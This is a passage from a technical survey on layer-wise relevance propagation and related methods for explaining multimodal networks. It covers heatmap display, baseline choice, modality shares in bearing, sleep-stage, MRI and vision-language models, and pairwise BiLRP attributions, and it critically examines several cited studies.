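The comparison on XJTU-SY probably overstates the new network's large advantage over the other two. If the labels fall evenly from 1 to 0, always predicting 0.5 would give an average error of 0.25, slightly lower than either competitor's. In the CARLE paper, Razzaq and Zhao reported an average error of 0.113 for CARLE on the same five bearings. They don't explain why its error is so much higher in the new comparison.

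Compared with the earlier figure, the new network is about as accurate as CARLE on XJTU-SY with roughly 28% less training data, so the claim that it needs fewer recordings holds up reasonably well there. On PRONOSTIA, it used about 48% less training data, but CARLE was clearly more accurate on average. The paper's summary that the network matches and sometimes outperforms earlier models is fair for XJTU-SY but somewhat generous for PRONOSTIA.

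The claim about resistance to noise also does not depend on LRP. With three kinds of artificial noise, the predictions for XJTU-SY hardly changed, while those for PRONOSTIA got slightly worse in two of the three conditions. Razzaq and Zhao illustrate this with one bearing per condition.

The claims about explanation are weaker. It is reasonable to hypothesize that the network relies on peaks and on the standard deviation, and CARLE and how the bearing tests ended give this some support. The heatmaps add little evidence for it unless the program used better propagation rules than the ones printed in the paper. Either way, they can't show that the predictions are trustworthy.

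Most of the faults would be easy to repair. The basic plan is sound, since it records additions and concatenations and returns a separate map for each modality. One would sum the relevances at the concatenation, divide them at additions according to each path's contribution, pass them unchanged through ReLU layers, and correct the sign in the convolution rule. Resizing should only rearrange relevance. For the LSTM, attention and normalisation layers, one could use the published rules that treat gates, attention weights and standard deviations as constants.

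These repairs would not require retraining, so Razzaq and Zhao, or anyone else with the trained network, could produce new heatmaps and compare them with the old ones. Separating the image from the sensor, however, requires new networks.

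## How to read relevance over a signal image and over extracted features

With correct rules, the backward pass through the bearing network returns 32,007 signed numbers, one for each pixel and one for each feature. Readers usually see these numbers as colours, and the conversion can change what a heatmap seems to show.

### From numbers to colours

Signed relevance needs a colour map centred at zero. Becker, Ackermann and colleagues (2018) use red for positive relevance and blue for negative in *Interpreting and Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Classification of Audio Signals*. If relevances run from −1 to 3 and the software instead spreads its colours evenly over that range, the neutral colour falls at 1. An input with a relevance of 0.5 then looks blue, although it raised the score.

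Taking absolute values removes the sign of each relevance, so evidence of wear and evidence of health get the same colour. Blurring, which replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbourhood, makes a speckled map easier to read. But neighbours with relevances of 1 and −1 average to zero, so a region full of conflicting evidence can look like one that the network ignored. Some displays also compress the values. To make weak relevances visible in one set of pictures, Letzgus and colleagues raise all relevances to the power of 0.7, which shrinks a tenfold difference to a fivefold one.

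Most displays also divide each map by its largest value. *CNN-LRP* (Zang, Ding and colleagues, 2021) scales its LRP maps of radar images to between −1 and 1 and the maps of a rival method to between 0 and 1, and uses different colour maps for the two to avoid confusion. The two maps of a multimodal network come from the same method and split the same score between them, so they normally share a colour map, and readers will naturally compare them.

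Suppose a network predicts 40 hours of life. The image receives 30 hours of relevance, spread evenly over 3,000 pixels, and the features receive 10 hours, of which the standard deviation gets 5. If each map has its own colour scale, a pixel with 0.01 hours and a feature with 5 hours are equally red. With a common scale, the pixels are almost colourless and the features seem to dominate, although the image received three times as much relevance. Neither scale shows the totals, so they have to appear as numbers.

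### Evidence from an empty pixel

Like LRP-0, the epsilon, gamma and alpha-beta rules assign no relevance to an input of zero. Becker and colleagues padded their recordings with zeros to a standard length, and the padding received no relevance.

That is harmless as long as zeros carry no information. In a signal image, though, the absence of a peak may be the best evidence that a bearing is healthy. Let $p$ be a pixel that is 1 if a peak passes through it and 0 if it is empty, and let a health score be

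$$y = \text{ReLU}(1 - p)$$

For an empty pixel, the score is 1. The pixel contributes $-1 \cdot 0 = 0$, so LRP-0 assigns all the relevance to the bias and none to the pixel, even though its emptiness determined the score. Occlusion with zeros misses this too, because the pixel is already zero. One would have to draw a peak there to see the score drop.

If we subtract 1 from every pixel, an empty pixel becomes −1 and a peak becomes 0. The network computes the same score with the formula $\text{ReLU}(-p)$, which has no bias. The empty pixel now contributes $-1 \cdot -1 = 1$ and gets all the relevance.

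Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, carried out this shift on a network that recognises handwritten digits. One version took pixels between 0 and 1, and the other took pixels between −1 and 0, with the first layer's biases adjusted to compensate. The two versions had identical weights, predictions and plain gradient maps, but their LRP maps differed. The researchers could also make a checkered pattern appear in the heatmap by adding a fixed pattern, instead of a constant, to all the images.

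LRP's two maps are defensible as answers to different questions, since zero stands for an empty pixel in one coding and a full pixel in the other. But the person reading the heatmap rarely chose the coding, which is often a by-product of how someone prepared the data for training.

The heatmap also depends on the first-layer rule. With the lowest and highest pixel values set to 0 and 1, the $z^B$ rule gives the empty pixel a contribution of 1, and since the rule leaves out the bias, the pixel gets all the relevance. Shifting the coding doesn't change this result if the two limits shift as well, because the shift cancels out of the formula. The $w^2$ rule is also unaffected by the shift. But both rules can colour large areas of empty background, which makes the map busier.

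An image of a plotted trace is mostly background. If the background pixels are zero, the rules that multiply by the input can place relevance only on the trace. Relevance will therefore follow the trace whatever the network has learned, but how it is distributed along the trace may be informative about the network.

### Waveforms, plotted traces and spectrograms

A network can receive a signal as a list of samples (a raw waveform), as a plotted trace, or as a spectrogram, a picture with time on one axis, frequency on the other, and brightness showing strength. Becker and colleagues compared waveforms and spectrograms on recordings of people saying the digits from zero to nine. On one task, telling male speakers from female ones, the network given spectrograms was 96% accurate and the network given waveforms was 92% accurate.

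On the spectrograms, most of the relevance lay at low frequencies. This suggested that the network relied on the fundamental frequency of the voice and its first multiples (harmonics), which differ between men and women. The researchers tested this by stretching or compressing the frequency axis so that male voices had roughly the pitch of female ones and vice versa. Accuracy fell to 20%, so the network now usually gave the opposite answer.

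The waveform heatmaps did not lead to any such hypothesis. Relevance fell mainly on samples with large amplitudes, as is partly expected from rules that multiply by the input. But amplitude did not fully explain the relevance. In the digit task, accuracy fell from 93% to 77% when the 1% of samples with the highest relevance were set to zero, but only to 85% for the 1% with the largest amplitudes and 92% for a random 1%.

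The zero problem also arises in spectrograms. Becker and colleagues converted signal strengths to decibels and subtracted the average training spectrogram, so a value of zero means average loudness at that time and frequency, not silence. As a result, a missing tone can receive relevance and a tone of average strength receives none.

In a plotted trace, by contrast, a sample near zero is still drawn, so it can receive relevance. But steep parts of the line cover more pixels. If two successive samples lie 40 rows apart, the line between them covers about 40 pixels, while a flat step covers one or two. Even if every drawn pixel had the same relevance, peaks and rapid fluctuations would look more important than quiet stretches. Dividing each column's relevance by its number of drawn pixels would show how much of the pattern comes from the drawing.

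### Carrying relevance through a fixed transform

LRP can produce a heatmap over frequencies even for a network trained on waveforms. In *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023) add two layers in front of a trained network. The first converts the signal to frequencies with a Fourier transform, and the second converts it back. The network receives the same signal, so it needs no retraining, and LRP can carry relevance back through the second layer to the frequencies.

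Each sample $x_n$ is a sum of contributions $z_{kn}$ from the frequencies $k$, so the basic rule applies:

$$R_k = \sum_n \frac{z_{kn}}{x_n} R_n$$

The smallest example has two samples, 3 and 1, and a network that subtracts the second from the first. The score is 2 and the relevances are 3 and −1. The average, 2, and half the difference, 1, also describe the signal, because 3 = 2 + 1 and 1 = 2 − 1. The average receives two thirds of the first sample's relevance, which is 2, and twice the second's, which is −2, for a total of 0. The half-difference receives 1 from each sample, for a total of 2. These new relevances show clearly that the network ignores the average, which the original ones did not.

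The formula divides by $x_n$, so it requires relevance proportional to the sample's value, as under the LRP-0, epsilon and gamma rules. It can't handle samples of exactly zero, so Vielhaben and colleagues pass on no relevance from them. If the two samples are 2 and 0, the average and the half-difference then receive 1 each, although the network still ignores the average. Few sensor readings are exactly zero, but padding is, and so is the middle of the range in some coarse recordings.

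The first test of the method used artificial signals, in which a network had to detect up to four known frequencies. The right frequencies received 94% of the positive relevance with little noise and 80% with strong noise. A version that also shows time, using windows a tenth as long as the signal, placed only 36% on the right frequencies with little noise, because short windows cannot separate similar frequencies. Gradient times input scored the same as LRP throughout, so the benefit here came from the change of axes.

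Vielhaben and colleagues compared a network trained on waveforms of the male and female voices with one trained on their frequency spectra. On the shared frequency axis, the two networks' relevances had a correlation of only 0.43. The waveform network used the fundamental frequency and one or two harmonics, while the spectrum network relied mostly on the fundamental. For female voices, the spectrum network also used frequencies of 18 to 20 cycles per second, which are noise. It was more accurate than the waveform network, at 98% against 92%.

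Their most striking case is a network that sorts heartbeats in electrocardiograms (ECGs) into five classes with 95% accuracy. For one normal beat, the heatmap over time highlighted the sharp central spike, which cardiologists also use. The heatmap over frequencies showed much of the relevance at frequency zero, the signal's mean. The mean had the highest relevance of all frequencies in 44% of the test samples, and the researchers conclude that the network had learned a shortcut.

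This conclusion needs some caution, because shifting the scale of the recordings changes their mean. If the zero point were different and the biases compensated, the network would make the same predictions, but the relevance of the mean could be much larger or vanish. A more direct test would be to add a small constant to each recording and check whether the predicted class changes.

Newer methods look for important frequencies without LRP. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026) describes two of them. FreqRISE hides random sets of frequencies and records how the output changes, which takes many runs and often gives noisy maps. FLEXtime learns which frequency bands the network needs, but it assumes that the signal's properties stay the same over time. The signal from a worn bearing that knocks occasionally would violate that assumption.

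Inspection layers need an invertible linear transform. Plotting a trace is not linear, so the method would not work on the bearing network's image, but it would work on a version of the network that took the samples directly.

### Features at their mean, and features that overlap

Before training, engineers often standardise features by subtracting the training mean and dividing by the standard deviation. If the mean kurtosis in the training data is 5, a bearing with a kurtosis of 5 has a standardised value of 0, so kurtosis gets zero relevance no matter how heavily the network weights it. If the engineer had instead rescaled the feature to between 0 and 1, zero would be the lowest kurtosis in the training data, and kurtosis could get considerable relevance for the same bearing.

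*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* defends assigning zero relevance to a feature at its average value. Standardising makes the average input the point of comparison, so a feature at its average does not move the prediction away from the average case. This is reasonable if the average case is a useful comparison. For bearings that ran from new to broken, the average mixes healthy and damaged states and may not match any real bearing. An average kurtosis late in a test may also be informative, because one would expect it to be high by then.

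Features that carry the same information cause a different problem. If two features are identical and both equal 2, these three linear models always give the same output:

| Weights | Output | Relevance of first feature | Relevance of second feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 and −2 | 2 | 6 | −4 |

Each row correctly describes its own model, but nothing in the data favours one row over another, so the relevances give little information about which feature matters for the bearing. The model that training produces depends on details such as a penalty on large weights, which favours the second row. In the third row, the second feature seems to be evidence against the prediction, and the absolute relevances add up to 10, although the score is 2.

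Real features are rarely identical, but many overlap. The standard deviation and the energy of a vibration both rise as it gets stronger, so a high relevance for one and a low relevance for the other may only reflect how training happened to divide the weight between them. The signed relevances sum to 2 in every row, so it is much safer to report one total for a group of overlapping features. Training the network several times from different random starting weights would also show whether a ranking is stable.

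Retraining a model on only the most relevant features is a weaker check. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* describes an air-pollution model in which a small subset of the inputs received about 80% of the relevance. A new model trained on only those inputs was about as accurate. This shows that the subset is sufficient, but a discarded feature that overlaps with it might have worked equally well.

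The relevance of an extracted feature also does not show which part of the signal produced it. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the samples' distances from their mean, divided by the fourth power of the standard deviation. A signal of 1,000 samples, in which 999 alternate between 1 and −1 and one is a spike of 10, has a kurtosis of about 9.1, compared with 1 without the spike. A heatmap over features might show a high relevance for kurtosis, but it would look the same wherever the spike occurred.

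One can recover the location by treating the feature's calculation as another layer below the network. If the standard deviation is held constant, as in the LRP rules for normalisation, each sample receives relevance in proportion to its fourth power. The spike then receives 91% of the kurtosis feature's relevance. This ignores the fact that the spike also raises the standard deviation, which lowers the kurtosis, but an engineer can still see where to look.

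### When the prediction is close to zero

Near the end of a bearing's life, the relevances add up to almost zero and can then be unstable, as a simple model shows. In this model, predicted life is $1 - d$, where $d$ measures damage from 0 to 1. If $d$ is 0.98, then 0.02 of the life remains.

| Treatment of the bias | Relevance of damage | Relevance of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Bias receives its share | −0.98 | 1 |
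| Bias left out of the rule | 0.02 | none |
| Bias receives its share, backward pass starts from 1 | −49 | 50 |

The first row is what an engineer would hope for. In the second row, the input relevance sums exactly to the prediction, as conservation requires, but damage appears to be weak evidence for a longer life. After scaling by the largest value, the 0.02 would be bright red.

The last row follows a variant in *Disentangling a Deep Learned Volume Formula* (2020), which adapts LRP to regression by starting from a relevance of 1 instead of the predicted value. The relevances are then fractions of the prediction, which are convenient for ordinary predictions but become very large when the prediction is close to zero.

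A better remedy is to choose the comparison deliberately. If we ask why the prediction is 0.02 and not 1, the value for a new bearing, the difference to explain is −0.98. Letzgus and colleagues' method explains this difference by rewriting the last two layers. It caps the activations in the layer before the output at a common level, chosen so that what remains adds up to the difference. The cap reduces large activations the most, and these tend to represent coarse effects.

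In the auction example, with bids of 1,100 and 900, one neuron represents the sum of the bids and another the difference between them. Measured from zero, the difference neuron accounts for 100 of the 1,100, or 9%. Measured from the base price of 1,000, the cap is 100 and the neuron accounts for 50 of the remaining 100. After the rewriting, the coarse effect of the sum is still present but no longer hides the fine effect of the difference.

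Letzgus and colleagues checked the approach on five small datasets, where they could compute Shapley values for comparison. The error relative to those values was about 22% lower than when they only rescaled the original LRP values to add up to the new difference. Retraining the network was nearly as good, with an error 17% lower. The gains are moderate, and agreement with Shapley values is only one possible standard.

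The effect is easier to see in a network that estimates age from photographs. The heatmap for a 96-year-old showed the whole face in red when the reference age was 10, but singled out the area around the eyes when it was 80. For a baby, the hat became more important as the reference age rose, possibly because the network treated it as white hair. Similarly, one heatmap could compare a bearing with a new one, and another could compare it with its own state a week ago.

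### Tests on a system with known equations

For most regression problems, nobody knows the correct relevances. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* avoids this problem by using the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that describe a simplified form of convection. The system is chaotic, so small differences in its state can grow quickly. The researchers trained a small network to predict the three variables a short time ahead, and it achieved an $R^2$ of 0.9999.

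The researchers knew the equations, so they could calculate the true sensitivity of each future variable to each present one. They multiplied these sensitivities by the present state to get a reference for LRP and gradient times input. For integrated gradients and Shapley values, they averaged the sensitivities along a path from a baseline.

Each family of methods agreed best with its own reference. Except for one LRP variant, the sizes of the attributions correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference and at only 0.19 to 0.33 with a mismatched one. Some of this agreement is expected, since each reference uses the same formula as a method in its family. The results still confirm that the families measure different things, even on a system with only three inputs.

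LRP with the epsilon or gamma rule had a correlation of 0.95 with gradient times input, but with the alpha-beta rule ($\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$) the correlation was only 0.68. The researchers had used the alpha-beta rule only in the second-to-last layer and the epsilon rule in all the others.

They also found that most explanations agreed least with the equations in the stable regions, where the network's forecasts were best. Errors grow slowly there, so a network can forecast well without having learned the right sensitivities. Because the references come from the equations and not from the network, a poor match may mean either that the method failed or that it correctly explained a network that had learned the wrong sensitivities.

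The paper advises users to choose a physically meaningful reference and report it, and to avoid the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ when the sign of an effect matters. It also recommends grouping correlated inputs, justifying any step that removes signs or averages values, and not taking accurate forecasts as evidence that a model has learned the physics. Users should decide what question the explanation has to answer before they choose a method. All of this advice also applies to bearings, although a bearing has no exact equations to check the result against.

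### What to print beside a heatmap

A reader needs additional information to interpret a pair of heatmaps. For the bearing network, a sufficient caption might give the predicted life as 0.12 and the reference as 1, so the maps explain a difference of −0.88. It would divide that difference into −0.50 for the image, −0.30 for the features and −0.08 for biases. It would list the rule and its settings for each type of layer, including the first layer. It would also state what zero means for a pixel and for each feature, and whether the two maps share a colour scale.

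All these numbers are available once the backward pass finishes, so putting them in the caption takes almost no extra work. Letzgus and colleagues recommend checking that the relevances add up to the prediction minus the reference. If biases prevent this, one can set them to zero in a copy of the network and repeat the check. With the totals in the caption, readers can do the addition themselves.

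## How much each modality contributed

A modality share is a modality's total in such a caption divided by the sum of the totals, expressed as a percentage. The image accounts for 57% of the −0.88, the features for 34% and the biases for 9%. Leaving the biases out of the sum raises the image's share to 62.5% and the features' share to 37.5%.

### Signed and absolute shares

The signed share of a modality $m$ adds up the relevances of its inputs as they are. The absolute share ignores their signs:

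$$S_m = \frac{\sum_{i \in m} R_i}{\sum_i R_i}, \qquad A_m = \frac{\sum_{i \in m} |R_i|}{\sum_i |R_i|}$$

Suppose one part of an image has relevance 6, another has −4, and the features have 3. The image's signed share is 40%, because its two parts largely cancel. Its absolute share is 77%. The signed share measures a modality's net effect on the score, and the absolute share measures how much evidence LRP attributed to it, for or against.

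Signed shares have no fixed range. If the image has a total relevance of 4 and the features have −3, the shares are 400% and −300%. Absolute shares always lie between 0 and 100%, but a modality's absolute share grows with its number of inputs if the heatmap is noisy. Suppose each of the bearing network's 32,000 pixels has a relevance of 0.001 or −0.001 at random, and the seven features have positive relevances that add up to 1. The pixels' relevances nearly cancel, and their sum is typically about 0.18 above or below zero. Their absolute values add up to 32, which gives the image an absolute share of 97%. Summing the relevances within blocks of 100 pixels before taking absolute values would lower that to about 72%, so the absolute share also depends on how finely one divides the image.

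Each modality's share also depends on the rule used at the fusion layer. In the small network used earlier to compare rules, the image's share ranged from 40% to 100%. The alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ leaves out negative contributions, so a positive score leads only to relevances that are positive or zero. The signed and absolute shares are then equal, which makes the result look tidier than it is.

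### Sleep stages from three signals

*Novel methods for elucidating modality importance in multimodal electrophysiology classifiers* (Ellis, Sendi and colleagues, 2023) calculated absolute shares for a network that recognises sleep stages. The network uses an electroencephalogram (EEG) of brain activity, an electrooculogram (EOG) of eye movements and an electromyogram (EMG) of muscle activity. These were recorded from 22 people with insomnia, who each spent one night on a placebo and one on the sleeping drug temazepam. The recordings gave 42,218 samples of 30 seconds, which experts had labelled as waking, rapid eye movement (REM) sleep or one of three non-REM stages (NREM1 to NREM3).

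The model is a one-dimensional convolutional network without separate branches. The three signals enter as channels, like the red, green and blue values of an image. Each filter in the first layer covers five time points of all three signals, so it mixes the modalities immediately. LRP therefore separates them only in its last backward step, and the rule for the first layer plays the same role as the fusion rule in a network with branches. One advantage is that the network has no deep branch where one modality could lose more relevance than the others.

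Ellis and colleagues used LRP with three settings: the epsilon rule with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the epsilon rule with $\varepsilon = 100$, and the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. They compared the results with ablation, which replaces a whole signal and records how the classifications change. One version replaced the signal with zeros and another with artificial noise. A third, local version measured the change in the predicted probability for each sample. For correctly classified samples, the rankings were as follows:

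| Stage | Ablation | LRP |
|---|---|---|
| Awake | EEG first | EEG first, with EOG and EMG closer behind than in local ablation |
| NREM1 | EOG, then EEG | Same order with two of the three settings |
| NREM2 | EEG, EOG, EMG | Same order |
| NREM3 | EEG, EOG, EMG | Same order |
| REM | EEG, EOG, EMG | Same order only with the epsilon rule and the small $\varepsilon$ |

The methods agreed well on NREM2 and NREM3, which made up more than 60% of the samples. For REM sleep, the ranking depended on the LRP setting. The methods also disagreed on many misclassified samples. When the network misclassified NREM1 as waking, for example, EOG generally had more relevance than EEG under LRP but not under ablation. Such errors were common, since the network's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was only 40% for NREM1, compared with 73% for NREM2.

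An average share can hide large differences between people. Overall, EEG was the most important signal for recognising waking, but EOG was more important in the first 20 minutes of one recording from subject 12. Later in the same recording, a burst of muscle activity coincided with a misclassification, and the EMG's share rose. LRP showed this rise more clearly than local ablation did.

Ellis and colleagues also used regression to test whether the shares varied with age, sex and medication. Sex had the most significant effects on the shares for correctly classified samples. This is weak evidence about men and women in general, because only seven of the subjects were men and thousands of samples from the same few people are not independent.

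The setting $\varepsilon = 100$, used for the regression and for subject 12, also makes almost all of the score disappear. Under this rule, a neuron with a value of 1 passes on only about 1% of its relevance, and the loss repeats in every layer. You can't see this loss in the shares because they still add up to 100%.

### What LRP compares a signal with

Replacing a signal can produce an input unlike any the network was trained on, and the network's response may reveal little about how it normally works. Ellis and colleagues argue that LRP avoids this risk because it doesn't alter the data. They consider a channel of zeros highly irregular for this kind of recording, since even a faulty electrode usually picks up interference from power lines. Their noise version of ablation imitates that interference with a weak 50-hertz sine wave plus random noise.

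The imitation may not have worked as intended. The recordings have 100 samples per second, so a 50-hertz sine wave that starts at zero is zero at every sample. Unless Ellis and colleagues shifted the wave, the network received only the random noise, whose standard deviation was a tenth of the signal's. In several cases, replacing signals with this noise still changed the classifications significantly more than replacing them with zeros did, so the results of ablation evidently depend on what replaces the signal.

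LRP avoids one part of the problem because it runs the network only on real recordings, but it still measures contributions from a reference point. For LRP-0 that point is zero, and the epsilon rule with a small $\varepsilon$ is almost the same. Ellis and colleagues had standardised each signal, so zero is a flat line at the signal's average, which is the input they object to in ablation. Both methods therefore depend on the flat line, but they may give different results because LRP makes the comparison neuron by neuron instead of feeding the flat line to the network.

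This could affect the finding that EMG matters little for any stage. Muscles go slack in REM sleep, and sleep experts use this as a sign of REM. The EMG is then almost flat, with standardised values near zero. The epsilon rule gives such values little relevance even if the network relies on their being small, and replacing them with zeros also changes little. Both methods could therefore miss the importance of EMG for the same reason.

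Ellis and colleagues support their finding with earlier evidence that adding EMG to EEG hardly helps to recognise waking, NREM2 and NREM3, but REM is not one of those stages. Replacing the EMG of REM samples with the EMG of a waking person would be a better test. They also note that they adapted the network from one designed for EEG, so it may be worse at extracting information from the other two signals. The shares therefore describe this network rather than the value of each signal for recognising sleep stages.

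### MRI sequences for liver tumours

The same kind of analysis could help hospitals decide which scans to make. In *Relevance analysis of MRI sequences for automatic liver tumor segmentation*, Chlebus, Abolmaali and colleagues (2019) trained a network to outline liver tumours from six magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) sequences, which show the same tissue with different contrast. Four were recorded 20 seconds, 60 seconds, 120 seconds and 15 minutes after a contrast agent was injected. Not every hospital records all six, so more hospitals could use a network that needed fewer.

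The network classifies every voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) as tumour or background, so it has many outputs. Chlebus and colleagues ran LRP for each output voxel in a chosen region and divided each relevance map by its sum, which gave every output voxel the same weight. They then added the maps, using equal numbers of tumour and background voxels so that the much larger background would not dominate. Each sequence's share is its signed relevance total divided by the total for all sequences.

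On average over 20 test patients, the 120-second sequence contributed the most and the 20-second sequence the least. The contributions followed almost the same pattern in all patients, except for those of the 15-minute sequence and T2, one of the two sequences not timed to the injection, which varied more. The researchers had expected the 15-minute sequence to contribute the most because an assistant had drawn the reference outlines on it, but it did not in every patient.

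Chlebus and colleagues conclude that the network learned to use all six sequences, since none had zero relevance. This is weak evidence, because a channel with non-zero weights will almost always receive some relevance, even if the network would do just as well without it. The size of a sequence's share doesn't show whether the sequence is needed either, because the sequences contain much of the same information and training may have divided the weight among them arbitrarily. To find out which sequences a hospital could omit, one would have to train networks without them and compare the outlines.

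### Questions about pictures

Visual question answering is a useful contrast because a picture and a question about it have much less in common than signals from one body or scans of one organ. Samek and colleagues trained their network on CLEVR, a set of 100,000 computer-generated pictures of simple objects such as spheres and cubes, with about ten questions each. The questions require counting objects, comparing them or understanding their relative positions. The network processes the question with an LSTM and the picture with convolutional layers, then chooses one of 28 possible answers. It was right 93.3% of the time.

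To see which words mattered, the researchers recorded the three most relevant words in every question of the validation set. These were the most frequent ones, with the number of questions in which they appeared among the top three:

| Question type | Gradient times input | Occlusion | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many objects? | "things" (6,555) | "what" (15,063) | "what" (9,363) |
| Same shape? | "object" (2,613) | "shape" (3,001) | "shape" (5,534) |
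| Which colour? | "color" (9,473) | "color" (12,506) | "color" (11,858) |

For counting questions, LRP ranked "how" and "many" next, whereas gradient times input gave more weight to words that occur in every type of question. LRP's ranking is sensible because the network has to recognise the type of question to answer it, and occlusion provides some independent support for this ranking.

The heatmaps of the pictures are most informative where the network was wrong. Samek and colleagues show the three wrong answers about colour in which the network was most confident. In each case, the most relevant object had the colour the network gave. One question was about a purple object mostly hidden behind a grey cube. The network answered "gray", and the relevance was on the cube. In the other two cases, the right object was visible but the relevance was on a different one, which suggests that the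 network identified the colour correctly but misinterpreted a phrase such as "in front of".

That is more useful to a developer than the error alone because it indicates which skill to improve. But three examples cannot show how often this happens, and the heatmap does not show why the network chose the wrong object. CLEVR records where every object is, so it is also suited to larger tests of heatmaps.

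A fair comparison of how much the picture and the question contributed would use their total relevances at the fusion layer. Comparing the sums of the two heatmaps would be a mistake because the researchers used different rules for each, so the picture's relevances are never negative, while the question's can have either sign.

### Inputs that count only together

Even a fair split of credit between the picture and the question would mean little for a question such as "What colour is the sphere?", because neither determines the answer alone. Samek and colleagues acknowledge that a heatmap cannot show whether several inputs contributed individually or only jointly.

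Two small functions make the problem concrete. With $x = y = 2$, both $x \cdot y$ and $x + y$ equal 4. If LRP splits the product equally, $x$ and $y$ each receive a relevance of 2 in both cases. Yet $x$ alone, with $y$ set to zero, gives 0 in the product and 2 in the sum. The joint effect is what remains of the output after subtracting the separate effects:

$$f(x, y) - f(x, 0) - f(0, y) + f(0, 0)$$

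| | $x \cdot y$ | $x + y$ |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance of $x$ and $y$ | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| Effect of $x$ alone | 0 | 2 |
| Effect of $y$ alone | 0 | 2 |
| Joint effect | 4 | 0 |

Like Shapley values, this separation depends on what counts as absent. If 1 stands for absence instead of 0, the joint effect in the product falls from 4 to 1.

Shapley values do not show the joint effect either, since they divide it equally between two inputs. For the product, they are again 2 and 2. *MM-SHAP* (2022) uses their absolute values to calculate the shares of text and image, which add up to 100%. On a benchmark where models must tell correct captions from subtly wrong ones, the text's average share was 62.4% for a version of the image-text model ALBEF trained to answer questions and 56.0% for a version trained to find objects from descriptions.

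The question-answering version failed the benchmark completely because it classified every correct caption as wrong. A measure based on lost accuracy would be of little use for such a model, whereas *MM-SHAP* can still calculate each modality's share of the contribution. This helps with diagnosis, but balanced shares do not show that a model performs well.

A method called DIME does separate the two kinds of effect. According to *Towards Explainable Multimodal Sensing for Swimming Analysis* (Camilleri, Camilleri and colleagues, 2025), DIME divides a prediction into a contribution from each modality and an interaction between them, then explains each part with LIME, which Razzaq and Zhao also used on CARLE. In visual question answering, a large interaction would be a good sign, while a large contribution from the question alone would suggest that the network answers without using the picture.

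### Relevance for pairs of inputs

Second-order methods go further and assign relevance to pairs, such as a word and a region of a picture. They suit models with two encoders, networks that each turn one input into a list of numbers called an embedding. The model's output measures how similar the embeddings are by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products:

$$y = \sum_{m=1}^{h} \phi_m(x)\, \phi'_m(x')$$

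Here $\phi_m(x)$ and $\phi'_m(x')$ are the $m$-th entries of the two embeddings. Every term in the score is a product of one entry from each embedding. The score would be zero if either input were missing, so it is almost meaningless to assign each modality a share of it.

*Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) introduces BiLRP for this kind of model. It runs ordinary LRP separately for every entry of both embeddings. If $R_{im}$ is the relevance of input $i$ for entry $m$ of the first embedding, and $R'_{jm}$ is that of input $j$ for entry $m$ of the second, the relevance of the pair is

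$$R_{ij} = \sum_{m=1}^{h} R_{im} R'_{jm}$$

Suppose a picture shows a cat and a sofa, and its caption contains both words. The cat region contributes 2 to the first entry of the picture's embedding, and the sofa region contributes 2 to the second. In the caption's embedding, "cat" contributes 1 to the first entry and "sofa" contributes 1 to the second. The score is 2 · 1 + 2 · 1 = 4, and BiLRP assigns 2 to the pair of cat region and "cat" and 2 to the pair of sofa region and "sofa".

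If a faulty text encoder swapped the two words' entries, the score would still be 4, and an ordinary heatmap would still highlight both regions and both words equally. BiLRP would reveal the fault by pairing the cat region with "sofa" and the sofa region with "cat".

BiLRP takes two LRP passes per embedding entry, or 1,024 passes for embeddings of 512 numbers. This is still much less computation than propagating relevance for all pairs of neurons through every layer, which *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* shows would give exactly the same result. The number of input pairs also grows quickly with the size of the input. *Insightful analysis of historical sources at scales beyond human capabilities* (2023), which applies BiLRP to images, suggests grouping pixels into patches to reduce the number of pairs.

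BiLRP multiplies the results of LRP passes, so it inherits their weaknesses. *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (2024) therefore combines BiLRP with special rules for transformers and notes that its robustness depends directly on how reliably those rules propagate relevance. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) describes integrated Jacobians, which provide the two factors without LRP by averaging derivatives over a series of intermediate inputs.

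*Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (2024) applies pair scores to CLIP, a widely used model that matches pictures with captions. CLIP is trained only to match whole captions with whole pictures, but the pair scores show that it also links individual words to the right objects. Objects that do not match the caption often lower the similarity between picture and caption. The scores also helped identify cases that CLIP handles poorly, such as partly hidden objects and settings like kitchens, where the same things tend to appear together.

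BiLRP's pair scores rely on the two inputs staying separate until the final multiplication. The bearing network combines its branches much earlier and passes the result through several more layers. Its output is therefore not a simple sum of products, and BiLRP does not apply to it directly.

### Vision-language models

Vision-language models, which generate text about pictures, also mix their inputs early. *Explain and Improve* (2020) had already applied LRP to generated text, using models that write image captions. For each word of a caption, it assigned a relevance to every pixel and every preceding word. It also used LRP in fine-tuning the models.

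In current models, researchers use modality shares to study hallucination, where a model describes something that is not in the picture or recording. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (Allouche and Keshet, 2026) used AttnLRP to calculate the signed share of the image or sound tokens. The image had a share of only 0.10 in LLaVA-1.5, a model with 7 billion parameters, and the sound had a share of 0.34 in Qwen2-Audio.

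A low share is not necessarily a fault. The text contains the name of the object to look for and the instruction to answer yes or no, so one would expect it to receive a lot of relevance, and nobody knows what the right share would be. Allouche and Keshet therefore also tested what happens when the share changes.

Their method is called LIME, for Learning Inference-time Modality Enhancement, and has nothing to do with the older explanation method of that name. Before the model generates a token, LIME makes small changes to the keys and values in its attention layers. It chooses these changes in up to seven optimisation steps by minimising

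$$-\frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{i \in P} \log \frac{e^{R_i/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{R_k/\tau}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}$$

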